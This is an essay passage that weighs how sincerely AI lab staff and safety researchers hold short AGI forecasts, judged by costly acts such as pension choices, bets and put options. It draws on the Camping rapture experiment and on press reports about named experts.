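Elon Musk said in 2024 that AGI would come in 2025, and later moved the date to 2026, according to Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement*. In January 2026 he told the Moonshots podcast: "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and that he expects everyone to have an income that buys whatever they want.

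Gizmodo says Musk makes outlandish predictions when he needs money, because investors are afraid of missing out. His AI company does need an enormous amount of money. But a founder who sincerely expected AGI next year would also want to raise as much as he could, so the fundraising is consistent with both sincere belief and rhetoric. Musk was also warning about extremely powerful AI in 2014, before he had founded any AI company.

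The better objection is that Musk risked no money of his own by advising people not to save for retirement. His fortune is around $700 billion, by Gizmodo's figure, so he doesn't need a retirement account under any forecast. A listener who takes his advice bears the whole loss if he is wrong. Musk also made the advice conditional, saying that saving would be irrelevant if any of what he and the host had said was true. We can conclude that he is willing to talk this way, but we learn very little about how confident he is.

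Lab leaders may also talk up AGI to recruit people or to influence regulation. An applicant may prefer a company that claims to be building the most important technology in history. A government that takes the danger seriously may write rules that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. But the same talk also puts off applicants who find it alarming or silly, and it can lead to rules that the labs don't want, which weakens both explanations.

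It is hard to identify lab leaders' motives from changes in their warnings about jobs. City Journal reports that some of them have begun to retreat from these warnings after political pushback. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in spring 2026 that he no longer expected the sort of "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies describe, and that his intuitions had been "just off". City Journal asks whether the leaders had been spreading fear to help their fundraising. A leader who had done that would drop the warning once it became a political problem, but a sincere leader might also drop it after noticing that unemployment among graduates was still only about 5%.

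These motives apply mostly to executives. An engineer doesn't have to raise money. Her shares gain value if investors expect AGI soon, but what she tells a reporter won't change the price much. At a nonprofit, lower-ranking staff have a motive too, because donors give more to prevent a near danger than a distant one, and a small staff depends on donations for its pay. But many of these employees could earn more in industry, so they probably believe in the cause.

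Ordinary staff have more to gain in standing among their friends and colleagues. The clearest case is talk of a "permanent underclass", the people who would stay poor once AI did most work and owners of capital received most income. The phrase began as something of an inside joke in San Francisco, according to City Journal. In one popular version, "You have [blank] months to escape the permanent underclass", the reader fills in their own AGI timeline. Then, in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI could leave some people in an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'".

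City Journal suggests that the phrase expresses status anxiety. It quotes Scott Alexander's remark that rank-and-file tech workers seemed worried about being "just bourgeois well-off rather than future oligarch well-off". A venture capitalist similarly reports that young workers with good but not extraordinary salaries fear that their jobs won't exist in a few years, and envy friends at the big labs who have already made enough to retire.

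This is plausible, but people can feel status anxiety and also sincerely believe the forecast. If these workers thought AI was a passing fad, they would have less reason to envy someone for holding its shares. They feel the gap because they expect it to become permanent. A more serious problem with the meme as evidence is that people repeat jokes without holding any view about them. It is also mostly evidence about people outside the labs, since most of those who envy lab staff don't work there. Someone who took the meme seriously would save more, so it doesn't support stories about people abandoning their pensions.

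The philosopher David Thorstad has raised a related worry about insular communities. In a close-knit group where nearly everyone expects AGI soon, people hear the same few arguments many times from friends who learned them from one another, so the agreement of fifty people may reflect only three or four independent opinions. Others may also take a newcomer less seriously if she doesn't expect AGI until 2050.

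Insularity is a reason to doubt that the forecasts are accurate, but members of an insular group can still sincerely believe them. If members gain standing by giving early dates, though, some will give earlier dates around others than they would in private, which is a reason to doubt their sincerity. It is also hard for outsiders to tell an insular group from an expert one. Lab researchers agree partly because they talk to each other and partly because they all use models that the public hasn't seen. Private answers would help in judging sincerity, and a record of past forecasts would help in judging accuracy.

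Reporters also distort the picture when they choose whom to quote, even if everyone they quote is honest. Suppose a reporter has access to 200 lab employees and wants one who has stopped saving. If 20% of staff have stopped, she is practically certain to find one. If only 2% have, her chance is still 98%, because the chance that all 200 are still saving is 0.98^200, or about 2%. So the story hardly helps us tell whether the share is 2% or 20%. It can fairly show that this happens and what it is like, but a headline that uses the plural is a problem because it suggests that many employees have stopped.

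### Reasons to keep quiet

People can also have reasons to say less than they believe. A researcher whose forecast rests on an unreleased model can't explain it to outsiders without breaking her contract, so she may avoid the subject. Someone who has stopped paying into a pension because of AI may not want to tell his parents. An employer trying to win customers or list its shares has reason to discourage staff from predicting disaster in public. The sources in the Axios report were anonymous, which suggests that a fair number of lab employees don't feel free to speak openly.

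Confidentiality agreements, fear of ridicule and pressure from employers don't explain very well why lab staff stay silent about their savings. Confidentiality agreements protect models and business plans, and would not usually stop an employee from mentioning that he has no pension. Ridicule is a weaker deterrent than it used to be, now that heads of labs talk about catastrophe themselves. Pressure from employers has clear limits, at least at Anthropic, where Hubinger and Marks were both working when they posted about extinction under their own names.

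I think the balance between exaggeration and understatement depends on the kind of evidence. In news stories, exaggeration is probably the larger problem, because reporters look for striking cases. In a staff survey that employees thought their managers might read, understatement could easily be the larger problem.

### Why a costly act is better evidence than a remark

A remark is evidence of a belief if people who hold the belief are more likely to make the remark than people who don't. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely they are to make it. To update, we convert our initial probability that the speaker holds the belief into odds, multiply by the ratio, and convert back.

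Suppose we think there is a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that a lab employee really expects money to be useless to her later in life. She then remarks that there is no point in saving. Say 40% of believers would make such a remark at some point, and 20% of non-believers would too, because it is a common joke in her office. Believers are then twice as likely to make the remark, so the odds double to 6 to 7, and the probability rises to 46%.

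Now suppose she instead empties her 401(k) and pays the early-withdrawal penalty. Perhaps 5% of believers would do this, compared with 0.25% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds become 60 to 7 and the probability rises to about 90%.

| What we observe | Chance if she believes it | Chance if she doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
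| She remarks that saving is pointless | 40% | 20% | 2 | 46% |
| She empties her 401(k) | 5% | 0.25% | 20 | 90% |
| She leaves her 401(k) alone | 95% | 99.75% | 0.95 | 29% |

The inputs are invented, but much follows from their general pattern. Emptying the account is a costly signal, meaning that a believer loses less by doing it than a non-believer, because the penalty is almost no loss to someone who doesn't expect to retire. A large penalty alone doesn't make the act strong evidence of belief. A billionaire who gives up a pension loses nothing he would notice, and an engineer who needs cash for a house deposit may accept the penalty whatever she thinks about AI. If such reasons were common enough that 2.5% of non-believers emptied their accounts, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2, the same as for the remark.

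If she leaves the account alone, the probability falls by only one point, because most believers leave theirs alone too. An act can therefore be strong evidence of belief even though its absence is almost no evidence of disbelief.

### Followers of Harold Camping

One experiment used money to measure sincere belief in the end of the world. Harold Camping, who ran the Christian network Family Radio, predicted that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011, leave everyone else to five months of horror, and destroy the world on 21 October. The network spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. Reporters found followers who were spending their savings or winding down their businesses.

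Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, wanted better evidence than these stories, because social pressure can lead people to exaggerate or understate their faith, and believers may make sacrifices to impress others. They reasoned that Camping's followers should place no value on money payable after 21 May, whether or not they expected to go to heaven.

The researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May. Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount he would rather receive in four weeks than get $5 that day. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether his choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew a ball. If he had circled the amount on it, he got a cheque for that amount, postdated by four weeks. Otherwise he got $5 immediately. People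 do best by answering truthfully, because their answers affect which payment they get but not how large it is. Participants gave no names and made their choices privately.

For comparison, the researchers recruited members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also believe Christ will return soon, but they think nobody can know the date. If Camping's followers were only professing their belief, they should have made the same choices as the Adventists.

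Of the 23 followers in the analysis, 22 preferred $5 immediately to any later amount, including $500, and the other wanted at least $200 to wait. The 29 Adventists were willing to wait for a median of $7 and an average of about $20, similar to the results of other experiments. Even with so few people, a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.01).

To turn the choices into a probability, Augenblick and colleagues assumed that both groups were equally impatient. The median Adventist treated $7 in four weeks as worth $5 now, so a later dollar was worth 5/7 of a present one. If a follower puts the chance of the Rapture at b, then $500 afterwards is worth $5 now when

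5 = (5/7) × (1 − b) × 500

which gives b = 98.6%. This is a minimum, because the followers turned down $500 and might have turned down more. In the questionnaire, most of them said that they were certain.

The study's main weakness is its small sample, drawn from people who attended Camping's meetings. About half of those the researchers approached declined after reading the consent form. Some objected that the choice seemed like gambling or work on the Sabbath. Those who objected were probably the stricter believers, so the experiment may have missed the most committed.

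A follower might also have used the form to profess his faith, even in private. This would not have cost much. Participants had either a 6% or a 50% chance that their choice would count. If it counted, accepting every amount above $5 was worth $79 on average, so a follower who insisted on the $5 gave up about $4 in expectation in the 6% group and $37 in the 50% group. Followers in the two groups chose alike, which is some evidence that they were not making a cheap gesture. Sums of thousands of dollars would have tested this properly, but research ethics rules did not allow them.

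Even so, the result is strong evidence that these people meant it. The economist Tyler Cowen concluded in *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (Marginal Revolution, 2016) that such groups "really mean it, at least in the experimental context".

The followers' response to the failed prediction complicates Van Leeuwen's distinction. Within two hours, a moderator on an online forum suggested that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. Members kept proposing new dates until Camping announced on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had occurred. The followers' belief had guided a private decision about money, as a factual belief would, but they were very reluctant to give it up. So someone who keeps moving a forecast may still be sincere each time.

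### Bets on the end of the world

Someone who bets on human extinction could not collect after winning, so the optimist pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms: Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would lose even if AI had taken over and spared a few people.

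Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains $100 for certain and loses $200 if the world doesn't end. If p is the chance that it ends, he breaks even when 100 = (1 − p) × 200, so he should accept if he thinks p is above 50%.

But having the money for 13 years is worth something in itself. Let r be the real interest rate at which he would be content to borrow if he were sure that the world would survive. He now breaks even when

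100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13

At r = 2%, p is 35%. At r = 5.5%, p is zero, because $100 grows to $200 in 13 years and the bet is an ordinary loan. Caplan describes his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

Caplan made a similar bet in 2026. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who will return $500 after inflation if the world is still here on the same date in 2030. Interest matters much less over this shorter period. If we take it as three and a half years, the break-even probabilities compare as follows:

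| Real interest rate | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colburn, 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 43% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 40% |

Each figure is only a lower bound on p for someone who accepts the bet purely for the money. Even that inference fails if he can borrow more cheaply elsewhere. With a bank loan at 3% above inflation, he would also owe nothing if the world ended, and less than $200 if it didn't. He would do better to take the loan and turn down the bet, however sure he is of doom.

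Yudkowsky had another reason to accept anyway. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the terms state that Yudkowsky is trying to exploit Caplan's ability to win bets to help keep the world from ending. This was presumably a joke, at least in part, but it shows that a public bet can be worth making for the publicity. We learn little about Yudkowsky's probability from a $100 bet that we couldn't learn from his writing. Colburn's bet is better evidence because he is in effect borrowing at about 20% a year above inflation, though the amount is still small enough to be worth losing to make a point.

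Caplan also says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he thinks they would obviously do if they took their own view seriously. Whether they would depends on what they expect to earn if they survive. In the saving model with γ = 3 and even odds that the future matters, a person sure of earning as much later as now would borrow about 11% of her present income. If she expected to earn only half as much later, she would still save. Lenders also want monthly repayments starting immediately, so someone who borrows to enjoy the next three years has to pay instalments throughout them. Caplan has a point about people who are nearly certain of extinction and have safe jobs until then, but few people are in that position, and he is wrong to extend the point to anyone with a P(doom) of 10 or 20%.

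### Cowen's challenge

Cowen has similarly challenged people who worry about AI to bet against the stock market if they expect disaster. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are far out of the money. A put is a right to sell at a preset price, so it gains value when the market falls. "Far out of the money" means the preset price is well below today's, so the put is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Buyers can keep the rest of their money in shares. If they turn out to be wrong, they lose only what they spent on the puts, as with insurance they didn't need.

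Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously and sees a smaller risk that it kills everyone. Chivers argued that a bet against the market would lose money in the first case and that the winnings would be useless in the second. Cowen replies that most bad scenarios would pass through a stage of great alarm, when investors could sell the puts well before anyone died. He also dismisses the reply that investors already own AI shares, because those will probably earn a normal return even if the owner's theory is wrong, whereas a bet against the market is costly to hold without conviction. Hardly any of the worriers buy the puts, so he suspects that deep down they don't expect things to be so bad.

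As a rough example, suppose a put option costs $1, pays $50 if the market crashes within the year, and is fairly priced for the risk of ordinary crashes. Its buyer thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, or about 2% a year. If a quarter of those catastrophes would begin with a crash that left her time to sell, she should add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a payout. That raises her expected payout by 25 cents for each dollar she spends.

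On these assumptions, Cowen is right that she should buy some puts. But sellers of crash insurance usually charge more than it pays out on average, which could cancel her 25-cent advantage. She may also get little use from the winnings if the crash comes only a few months before the end. And a catastrophe might not start with a crash, since companies could be making record profits until they lost control of their systems. If she thinks only one catastrophe in twenty would start with a crash, the advantage falls to 5 cents and the trade is probably a bad one. So people with the same P(doom) can reasonably disagree about the puts if they differ on whether disaster would come suddenly and whether share prices would fall first.

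Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, writes that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, telling him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Some also recommend call options on stock indexes, which pay off if the market rises sharply. They believe AI will transform the economy and that this carries some risk of extinction. For an investor, the transformation matters more than the risk. In market terms, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. He concedes it is a little embarrassing that the safety view is so hard to distinguish from optimism.

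This is the best answer to Cowen, but it is only a partial one. Someone who bought Nvidia early because she expected rapid progress did trade on her beliefs, and could have lost a lot of money if progress had stalled. But the purchase is evidence only that she expected rapid progress, which the optimists expect too. The newsletter Strange Loop Canon notes another common answer, that nobody can foresee such an event and markets will always misjudge it. Cowen reasonably replies that if markets misprice the risk, the puts may be a bargain.

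A bet on higher long-term interest rates would avoid part of the problem, because Chow and colleagues argue that both rapid growth and extinction risk should push rates up. The bet would pay off when investors changed their minds, even without a crash. But in Maresca's later model safe rates fall instead, so even this bet requires a view about much more than AI.

Cowen's inference about what people believe deep down is weak because few people of any opinion buy far out-of-the-money puts. Many households don't buy insurance they would benefit from, either. If 3% of sincere pessimists and 1% of everyone else bought such puts, buying them would have a likelihood ratio of 3 for sincere pessimism, and not buying them would have a ratio of 0.98.

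### How to test lab staff

A test for lab staff would have to be different from the one for Camping's followers, who all expected money to become useless on the same day. Lab staff may expect extinction, shared abundance or the loss of their jobs, and these lead to different choices:

| Choice | Expects extinction | Expects abundance for everyone | Expects to lose job while capital keeps its value |
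|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now or $2,000 after inflation in 2031 | Now | Now | Later |
| Put options on the stock market | Only if a crash would come first | No | Probably not |
| Shares in AI companies | Sell in time to spend the money | Little reason to keep them | Keep or buy more |

If an experimenter offered only a choice between money now and money later, people who expected extinction and people who feared for their jobs could cancel out, because the first group would want the money sooner and the second would want it later. The average might then look like that of people who expect nothing unusual. The experimenter could also offer a choice between a payment in 2031 only if programmers' wages have halved and the same payment only if they haven't. An engineer who fears for her job should value the first payment highly, because it would come when she is more likely to be out of work.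 To separate extinction from abundance, the experimenter could offer something that would still be scarce in a rich world, such as land. It would appeal to people who expected abundance but not to those who expected extinction.

Beliefs held as probabilities are a greater difficulty. The Camping test worked because the followers were practically certain. If the median Adventist had thought there was a 10% chance of the world ending within the four weeks, she would have asked for $7.78 instead of $7, and the amounts individual Adventists asked for differed by far more than 78 cents. An experiment with a few dozen lab employees could detect near-certainty of extinction, but would have no realistic chance of detecting a P(doom) of 10%. That would require thousands of people, or large payments and very good information about how patient each person is.

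The best comparison group for lab staff would be engineers with similar pay and shares at a fast-growing company in another industry. Many lab staff expect to be rich soon simply because their shares are about to become easy to sell. A person who expects $2 million next year has less use for an extra $2,000 in 2031, so she may prefer the money now even if she has no unusual view about AI. Puts would also be a poor signal from lab staff, because somebody with nearly all her wealth in one AI company has a good reason to insure against a crash even if she thinks P(doom) is zero.

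Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on lab staff, so for now we have to judge individual reports, and a few questions are useful for that:

- What would the act have cost someone who didn't hold the belief? A remark on a podcast costs almost nothing, and giving up a degree or a large block of shares can cost a great deal.
- Did the person give a date and a probability? "Soon" fits any behaviour, and a person at 20% by 2030 should act very differently from one at 90%.
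- Did the belief come before the act? People often find grander reasons for old decisions.
- Do the person's other choices fit? Someone who expects money to be useless in five years should be reluctant to lock it up for ten, unless the choice makes no difference or has some other purpose.
- Would something else have been enough to produce the same act? Low pay, an approaching share sale, burnout or an attractive job offer can each explain a change that the person puts down to AI.

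## What named individuals say they have changed

Only two of the twelve people in the table below worked at a frontier lab when they described their plans, and neither account is about changing plans for a pension, home or family.

The first four cases come from Marketplace's 2023 story, and the last six come from Business Insider's November 2026 article on AI safety experts. The Greek news site imerazante.gr retells that article in the most detail. The two lab employees, both at Anthropic, gave their own accounts. Avital Balwit wrote the essay *My Last Five Years of Work* for Palladium magazine in May 2024. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2025) addressed researchers at MIT in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*.

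| Person and year | Employer at the time | Stated belief | Stated change | Direction | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Clymer, 2023 | Center for AI Safety, on a gap year from Columbia | AI will very probably replace most jobs within two decades | Doesn't expect to return to university | Less study | University records |
| Dan Hendrycks, 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Substantial chance of catastrophe in the longer term | Puts nothing into his 401(k) | Savings kept accessible | Account statements |
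| Sharon Korinek, 2023 | None; formerly in company finance | AI will be smarter than most humans | Extra holiday, no college fund, no return to office work | Less saving and work | Whether her children go to college |
| Anton Korinek, 2023 | University of Virginia | Same | Same holiday and college decisions | Less saving | Same |
| Avital Balwit, 2024 | Anthropic (lab staff) | The next three years may be her last of work | None described | None | Whether she still works after May 2027 |
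| Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, 2025 | Anthropic (lab staff) | AI able to do intellectual work in about two to five years | Advises students to change their plans | None for himself | Nothing to check |
| Roman Yampolskiy, 2026 | University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century on the present course | Pays the maximum into his pension, avoids investing in labs | No cut in saving | Account statements |
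| Adam Gleave, 2026 | FAR.AI (nonprofit) | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more, holds AI infrastructure shares | More saving | Account statements |
| David Krueger, 2026 | Evitable (nonprofit) | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Turned down industry pay, has no children, doesn't plan for retirement | Less pay and planning | Job offers |
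| Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026 | Balsa Research (nonprofit) | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Has invested on his AI views; retirement plans mostly as normal | Little change | Account statements |
| Nate Soares, 2026 | MIRI (nonprofit) | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | No 401(k) contributions for a decade | Less saving | Account statements |
| Andreas Kirsch, 2026 | Formerly Google DeepMind | Covid-scale catastrophe quite likely within five years without precautions | None | None | Account statements |

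### Pensions, holidays and shares

Someone who puts nothing into a 401(k) may still be saving elsewhere, as Hendrycks may have been in 2023. He was in his late twenties, and he told Marketplace that he put no money into his 401(k) because he wanted his savings to be easier to access if there were an armed conflict involving AI or some other disaster. He didn't say he was saving less.

Whether this makes sense depends on how likely he is to need the money early. Suppose he has $100 of pay to save, income tax takes 30%, and investments return 5% a year. Outside the 401(k), he invests the remaining $70 and has about $268 after thirty years and a 15% tax on the gain. Through the 401(k), he invests the full $100 and has about $303 after income tax. The extra $35 is worth about $8 today, and the usual penalty for taking the money out early is $10. On these figures, he should skip the account only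 if he thinks he has at least a 45% chance of needing the money soon. Current employees often can't withdraw from their 401(k) except as a loan or in hardship, which would lower that threshold. Employer matching would raise it.

His reason makes sense for someone who takes the risk of disaster very seriously. But it has little to do with extinction, since cash would also be useless after extinction.

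The Korineks come closest to the popular picture of people spending while they can. Sharon Korinek described herself as frugal and used to budgeting, but the couple had decided to take an extra, very expensive holiday. They could afford it partly because they weren't saving for college for their children, aged 8 and 6. A 529 plan, a tax-advantaged US account for education savings, seemed absurd to them. She had also not returned to an office job because she no longer saw the point. Her husband, an economist who studies AI, agreed with her.

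I find this account more convincing than a single remark about a pension, because the choices are consistent with each other and with the forecast, and they would cost the couple money if they turn out to be wrong. That cost is smaller than it sounds, because a family with a professor's salary can pay for college later out of income or by borrowing, and many American families never open a 529 plan.

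The six experts' answers from 2026 don't match how pessimistic they are. Yampolskiy gives the highest probability of extinction, but he pays as much as he can into his retirement accounts. Mowshowitz, at about 70%, plans for retirement mostly as he would have anyway. The two who don't plan for retirement are Soares and Krueger, who both put the probability at more than 50%.

The forecasts are easier to compare over the same period. Yampolskiy's 0.1% chance of surviving a century means about a 50% chance of surviving ten years if the yearly risk is constant, because 0.001^(1/10) is about 0.5. Soares expects roughly the same. Krueger's figure may apply to only five years, in which case he would put the chance of surviving ten at about 25%. So Krueger is probably the most pessimistic of the three about the next decade, and Yampolskiy and Soares could have almost the same forecast while making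 opposite decisions.

Yampolskiy explains that a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and he would rather not be poor if he survives. His argument is stronger than he makes it sound. If he retires in about twenty years and the risk is constant over time, his estimate gives him a 25% chance of living to retirement. The chance is lower if he thinks most of the danger comes early, but it would fall to about 0.1% only if nearly all the danger came before he retired.

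Income may explain much of the remaining difference between Yampolskiy and Soares. According to imerazante.gr, Yampolskiy is comfortable enough to make the maximum contributions, and he avoids luxury purchases. Someone on a smaller salary would have to give up more to do the same. He also refuses to invest directly in labs that develop advanced AI. His reasons are presumably moral, since someone who expected AI to become extremely powerful might otherwise want those shares.

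Unlike Soares, Gleave is saving more, because he fears that superintelligent AI could eliminate many jobs and make his future income uncertain. About half of his portfolio is in broad global share indexes. He also has large holdings in a semiconductor fund and in companies that supply AI developers, including CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, and the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix. He says that if AI disappoints, he will lose money on these holdings but will have many years of wages to make up for it.

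Gleave's shares work as insurance because they should do well in the futures in which he loses his job. But they may not protect him if AI disappoints. He runs an AI safety nonprofit, and donors may lose interest just as his shares fall. He would then be looking for work, perhaps in a technology industry that had just had a terrible year. Lab staff who hold shares in their employer face an even more concentrated version of this risk, whether they chose it or not.

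Mowshowitz also says he has invested based on his views about AI and made money. He doesn't disclose what he bought, so readers can't tell how much he risked. He says he still plans for retirement because he might reach it after all, and because being prepared gives him and his family some security in the meantime.

Krueger says he spends no time planning his retirement. He may still be saving for it, since employers can deduct pension contributions from pay automatically. His refusal of large financial incentives to work at technology companies is probably the most expensive act in the table, given what frontier labs pay. It is good evidence that he is seriously worried about AI, but weaker evidence about when he expects a disaster, because someone who expected one in 2050 might refuse the same jobs.

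Kirsch, the former DeepMind scientist, has changed nothing and invests conservatively. He understands why some researchers have stopped saving but wouldn't recommend it, because the future is very uncertain and people can still influence it. He is the closest the article comes to a lab insider, and his choices don't match the headlines, though one former employee is weak evidence about the thousands of people who work at the labs.

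### How the stories changed in the retelling

Nate Soares said of his retirement savings, "I haven't contributed for a decade." He therefore stopped long before *AI 2027* came out and can't have been responding to it. A reader would naturally suppose that he had stopped recently because of the latest AI models after seeing the headlines in IBTimes UK ("AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings", October 2026) and Mint ("Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement").

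His statement wasn't new in 2026 either, as he had already told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic that he wasn't saving for retirement. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, quotes his explanation: "I just don't expect the world to be around." That remark is better evidence of his motive than the podcast quotation, which describes only his retirement account. His career gives this motive some support. He has worked on AI alignment for more than twelve years, so he was already concerned about the danger when his contributions stopped, though that doesn't show how soon he expected it.

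Hendrycks told Wong that he expected everything to be automated by the time he could use any retirement funds, if people were still around. Both automation and possible extinction therefore gave him reason to doubt that a pension would be useful. Tangermann, summarising the article for the website Futurism, wrote that Hendrycks was "also expecting humanity to no longer be around by his retirement." This summary left out automation and said Hendrycks expected extinction, which he had raised only as a possibility.

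Kurir's *Šokantno priznanje poznatog istraživača veštačke inteligencije* repeated the same mistake in Serbia, telling readers that Hendrycks believes humanity won't survive until he retires. It also presented the two men as a growing number of experts who reject saving for a pension. Its headline gave Soares's remark as "The world will not exist!", though he said only that he doesn't expect it to.

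Tangermann also overstated Soares's certainty by writing that he assumes AI has already sealed humanity's fate. Soares told his podcast host that he doesn't think extinction is inevitable and that he does everything he can to prevent it. His choice to spend his career at MIRI would be hard to understand if he thought nothing could be done.

The coverage of the six experts was more careful about what each person said, but its emphasis was skewed. A Swedish version, Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, put Soares in the headline as the AI expert who doesn't save for a pension because he thinks we will be extinct in ten years. The article also covers Yampolskiy and Gleave, who do save, but it leaves out Mowshowitz and Kirsch, who have the most ordinary financial plans. As a result, two of the four people it covers don't plan for retirement, compared with two of six in the full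 group. Business Insider had warned that the six don't necessarily represent other researchers.

Each of these errors makes the people involved look more certain, more numerous or more recently alarmed than they are. I don't think any of the errors are deliberate.

### Leaving university, and smaller changes

Clymer's decision to leave university would be easier to verify than anyone's pension decisions. He was a second-year student of mathematics and computer science at Columbia when he decided in the autumn of 2022 to take a gap year. By May 2023 he was spending part of that year at the Center for AI Safety and didn't think he would return to Columbia. An officemate at the Center had left a computer science course at Stanford because AI was developing so fast.

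Clymer pointed to GPT-4 when he told a former classmate, "You're not going to have a computer science job." OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, months after he had left, so it can't be why he took the year off, though it may have helped persuade him not to return.

Clymer's forecast for jobs doesn't fully explain his decision either. He thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades, which left plenty of time for a degree to pay off. The forecast would explain his decision only if he also expected his own kind of job to be replaced much sooner than most, and his remark to the classmate suggests he did.

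His other reason is more persuasive. He wanted to work on AI safety while he could still help to prevent a catastrophe, and while the job still existed. He followed through on the part of his plan that he controlled by doing AI safety research, including at another nonprofit, Redwood Research. So he was changing careers as much as giving up on education, and plenty of students have left university early for a job they wanted more than a degree.

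Clymer compared his situation to getting a doctor's diagnosis, and said he wanted to be able to go home and hug his parents. A person on an online forum used almost the same comparison when describing how shorter timelines had affected them. They were still saving for retirement, but were spending more freely, giving more parties for people they loved, and donating only to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. They had also moved their career towards AI and found antidepressants helpful.

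Changes such as giving more parties are probably closer to what a sincere but uncertain believer would do than emptying a pension. Most of them require little sacrifice and are good for the person even if the forecast is wrong. That also makes them hard to use as evidence, because people make such changes for many other reasons. An interviewer who asked only about retirement accounts would have recorded no change.

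These accounts hardly mention housing. One member of the AI safety community said that buying property, a long education, a new car and a pension all make much less sense if superintelligence arrives within ten years. His own example of a changed plan was that he will probably never buy another pair of winter boots, though he noted that he lives in a fairly warm place.

### The two Anthropic employees

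Balwit was 25 when she wrote, "These next three years might be the last few years that I work." The title of her essay gives five years, so her forecast was loose, pointing to either May 2027 or May 2029. She had once worked as a freelance writer and had watched language models become able to do much of that work. She expected AI to do anything a remote worker can do, and to do it better, but thought electricians, gardeners and plumbers could keep working for much longer than five years.

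Balwit's Palladium essay is good evidence that an employee of a frontier lab thought her own career might end soon and was willing to say so under her own name. Its subject is whether people can be happy without work, though it is often grouped with stories about changed plans. To get to that question, Balwit openly assumes that a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or some other transfer will meet people's financial needs. That would remove most of the reason to save, but someone deciding how much to put into a pension can't simply assume it.

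If she stops working in 2027 or soon afterwards, it may be hard to tell whether AI was the reason. She wrote that she had not been "so financially fortunate" as to be close to voluntary retirement, but Anthropic's stock market listing could change that for someone who joined by 2024 and received shares. Retiring at 28 because she was rich would seem to confirm her forecast, but she meant that she would stop working because AI did her job.

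Sohl-Dickstein is a research scientist best known for originating diffusion models, the method behind many image generators. In a talk MIT recorded in August 2025, he asked what people should do if, within about two to five years, machines could do their intellectual work. He said that in his San Francisco circles, someone with a "really long timeline" expects AGI to take a decade.

A conversation with a graduate student had prompted the talk. The student said that AGI was about three years away, but later described plans to finish a PhD in another couple of years, find a postdoctoral position and then look for faculty jobs. Sohl-Dickstein objected to this "split system", in which people believe the forecast when talking over beers but ignore it when they plan their lives. He told the audience that if half your brain believes it, "you need to have your whole brain believe it."

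His talk is evidence against the popular story in one respect, since he would have had little reason to give it if everyone around him had already rearranged their lives. But his example was a student, and we can't assume that his colleagues at Anthropic behave the same way.

The student was also less inconsistent than he suggests. Someone who expects AGI in three years and has two years of a PhD left can expect to finish before it arrives. The later steps, such as looking for a job in 2028, are harder to defend, but the student didn't have to commit to them in 2025.

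His advice about risk has a similar weakness. People often choose a less exciting job because it seems safer. He argued that AI adds risk that nobody can avoid, so they should give less weight to safety and go for what they most want. That follows if AI threatens every career about equally, but if it threatens some more than others, the difference in risk still matters and may grow. He himself said that there might still be tenured professors for centuries, which would make an academic post a relatively safe choice.

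I find his advice about research projects stronger. He warned the audience not to spend two years on something they could do in three days with AI if they started two years later. A researcher who takes this seriously would choose quick projects, probably in a fairly large collaboration, and would avoid problems that more computing power will solve by itself. He admitted that this discourages open-ended exploration, and called that horrifying. The advice can be useful even to someone who doubts that AGI is near, because it requires only that AI tools keep improving quickly.

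He described one change in his own work. He now has Anthropic's model Claude make his plots, but anyone who found the tool convenient would do the same. He also said he worries about life after AI can do his job. He has two children and doesn't know what he should be teaching them, and he expects to need some source of self-worth other than research.

A lab job makes sense under almost any forecast, so both employees had less to change than the people outside the labs. Taking the job may itself have been the change they made, and someone checking their pensions for changes would miss it.

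### Children

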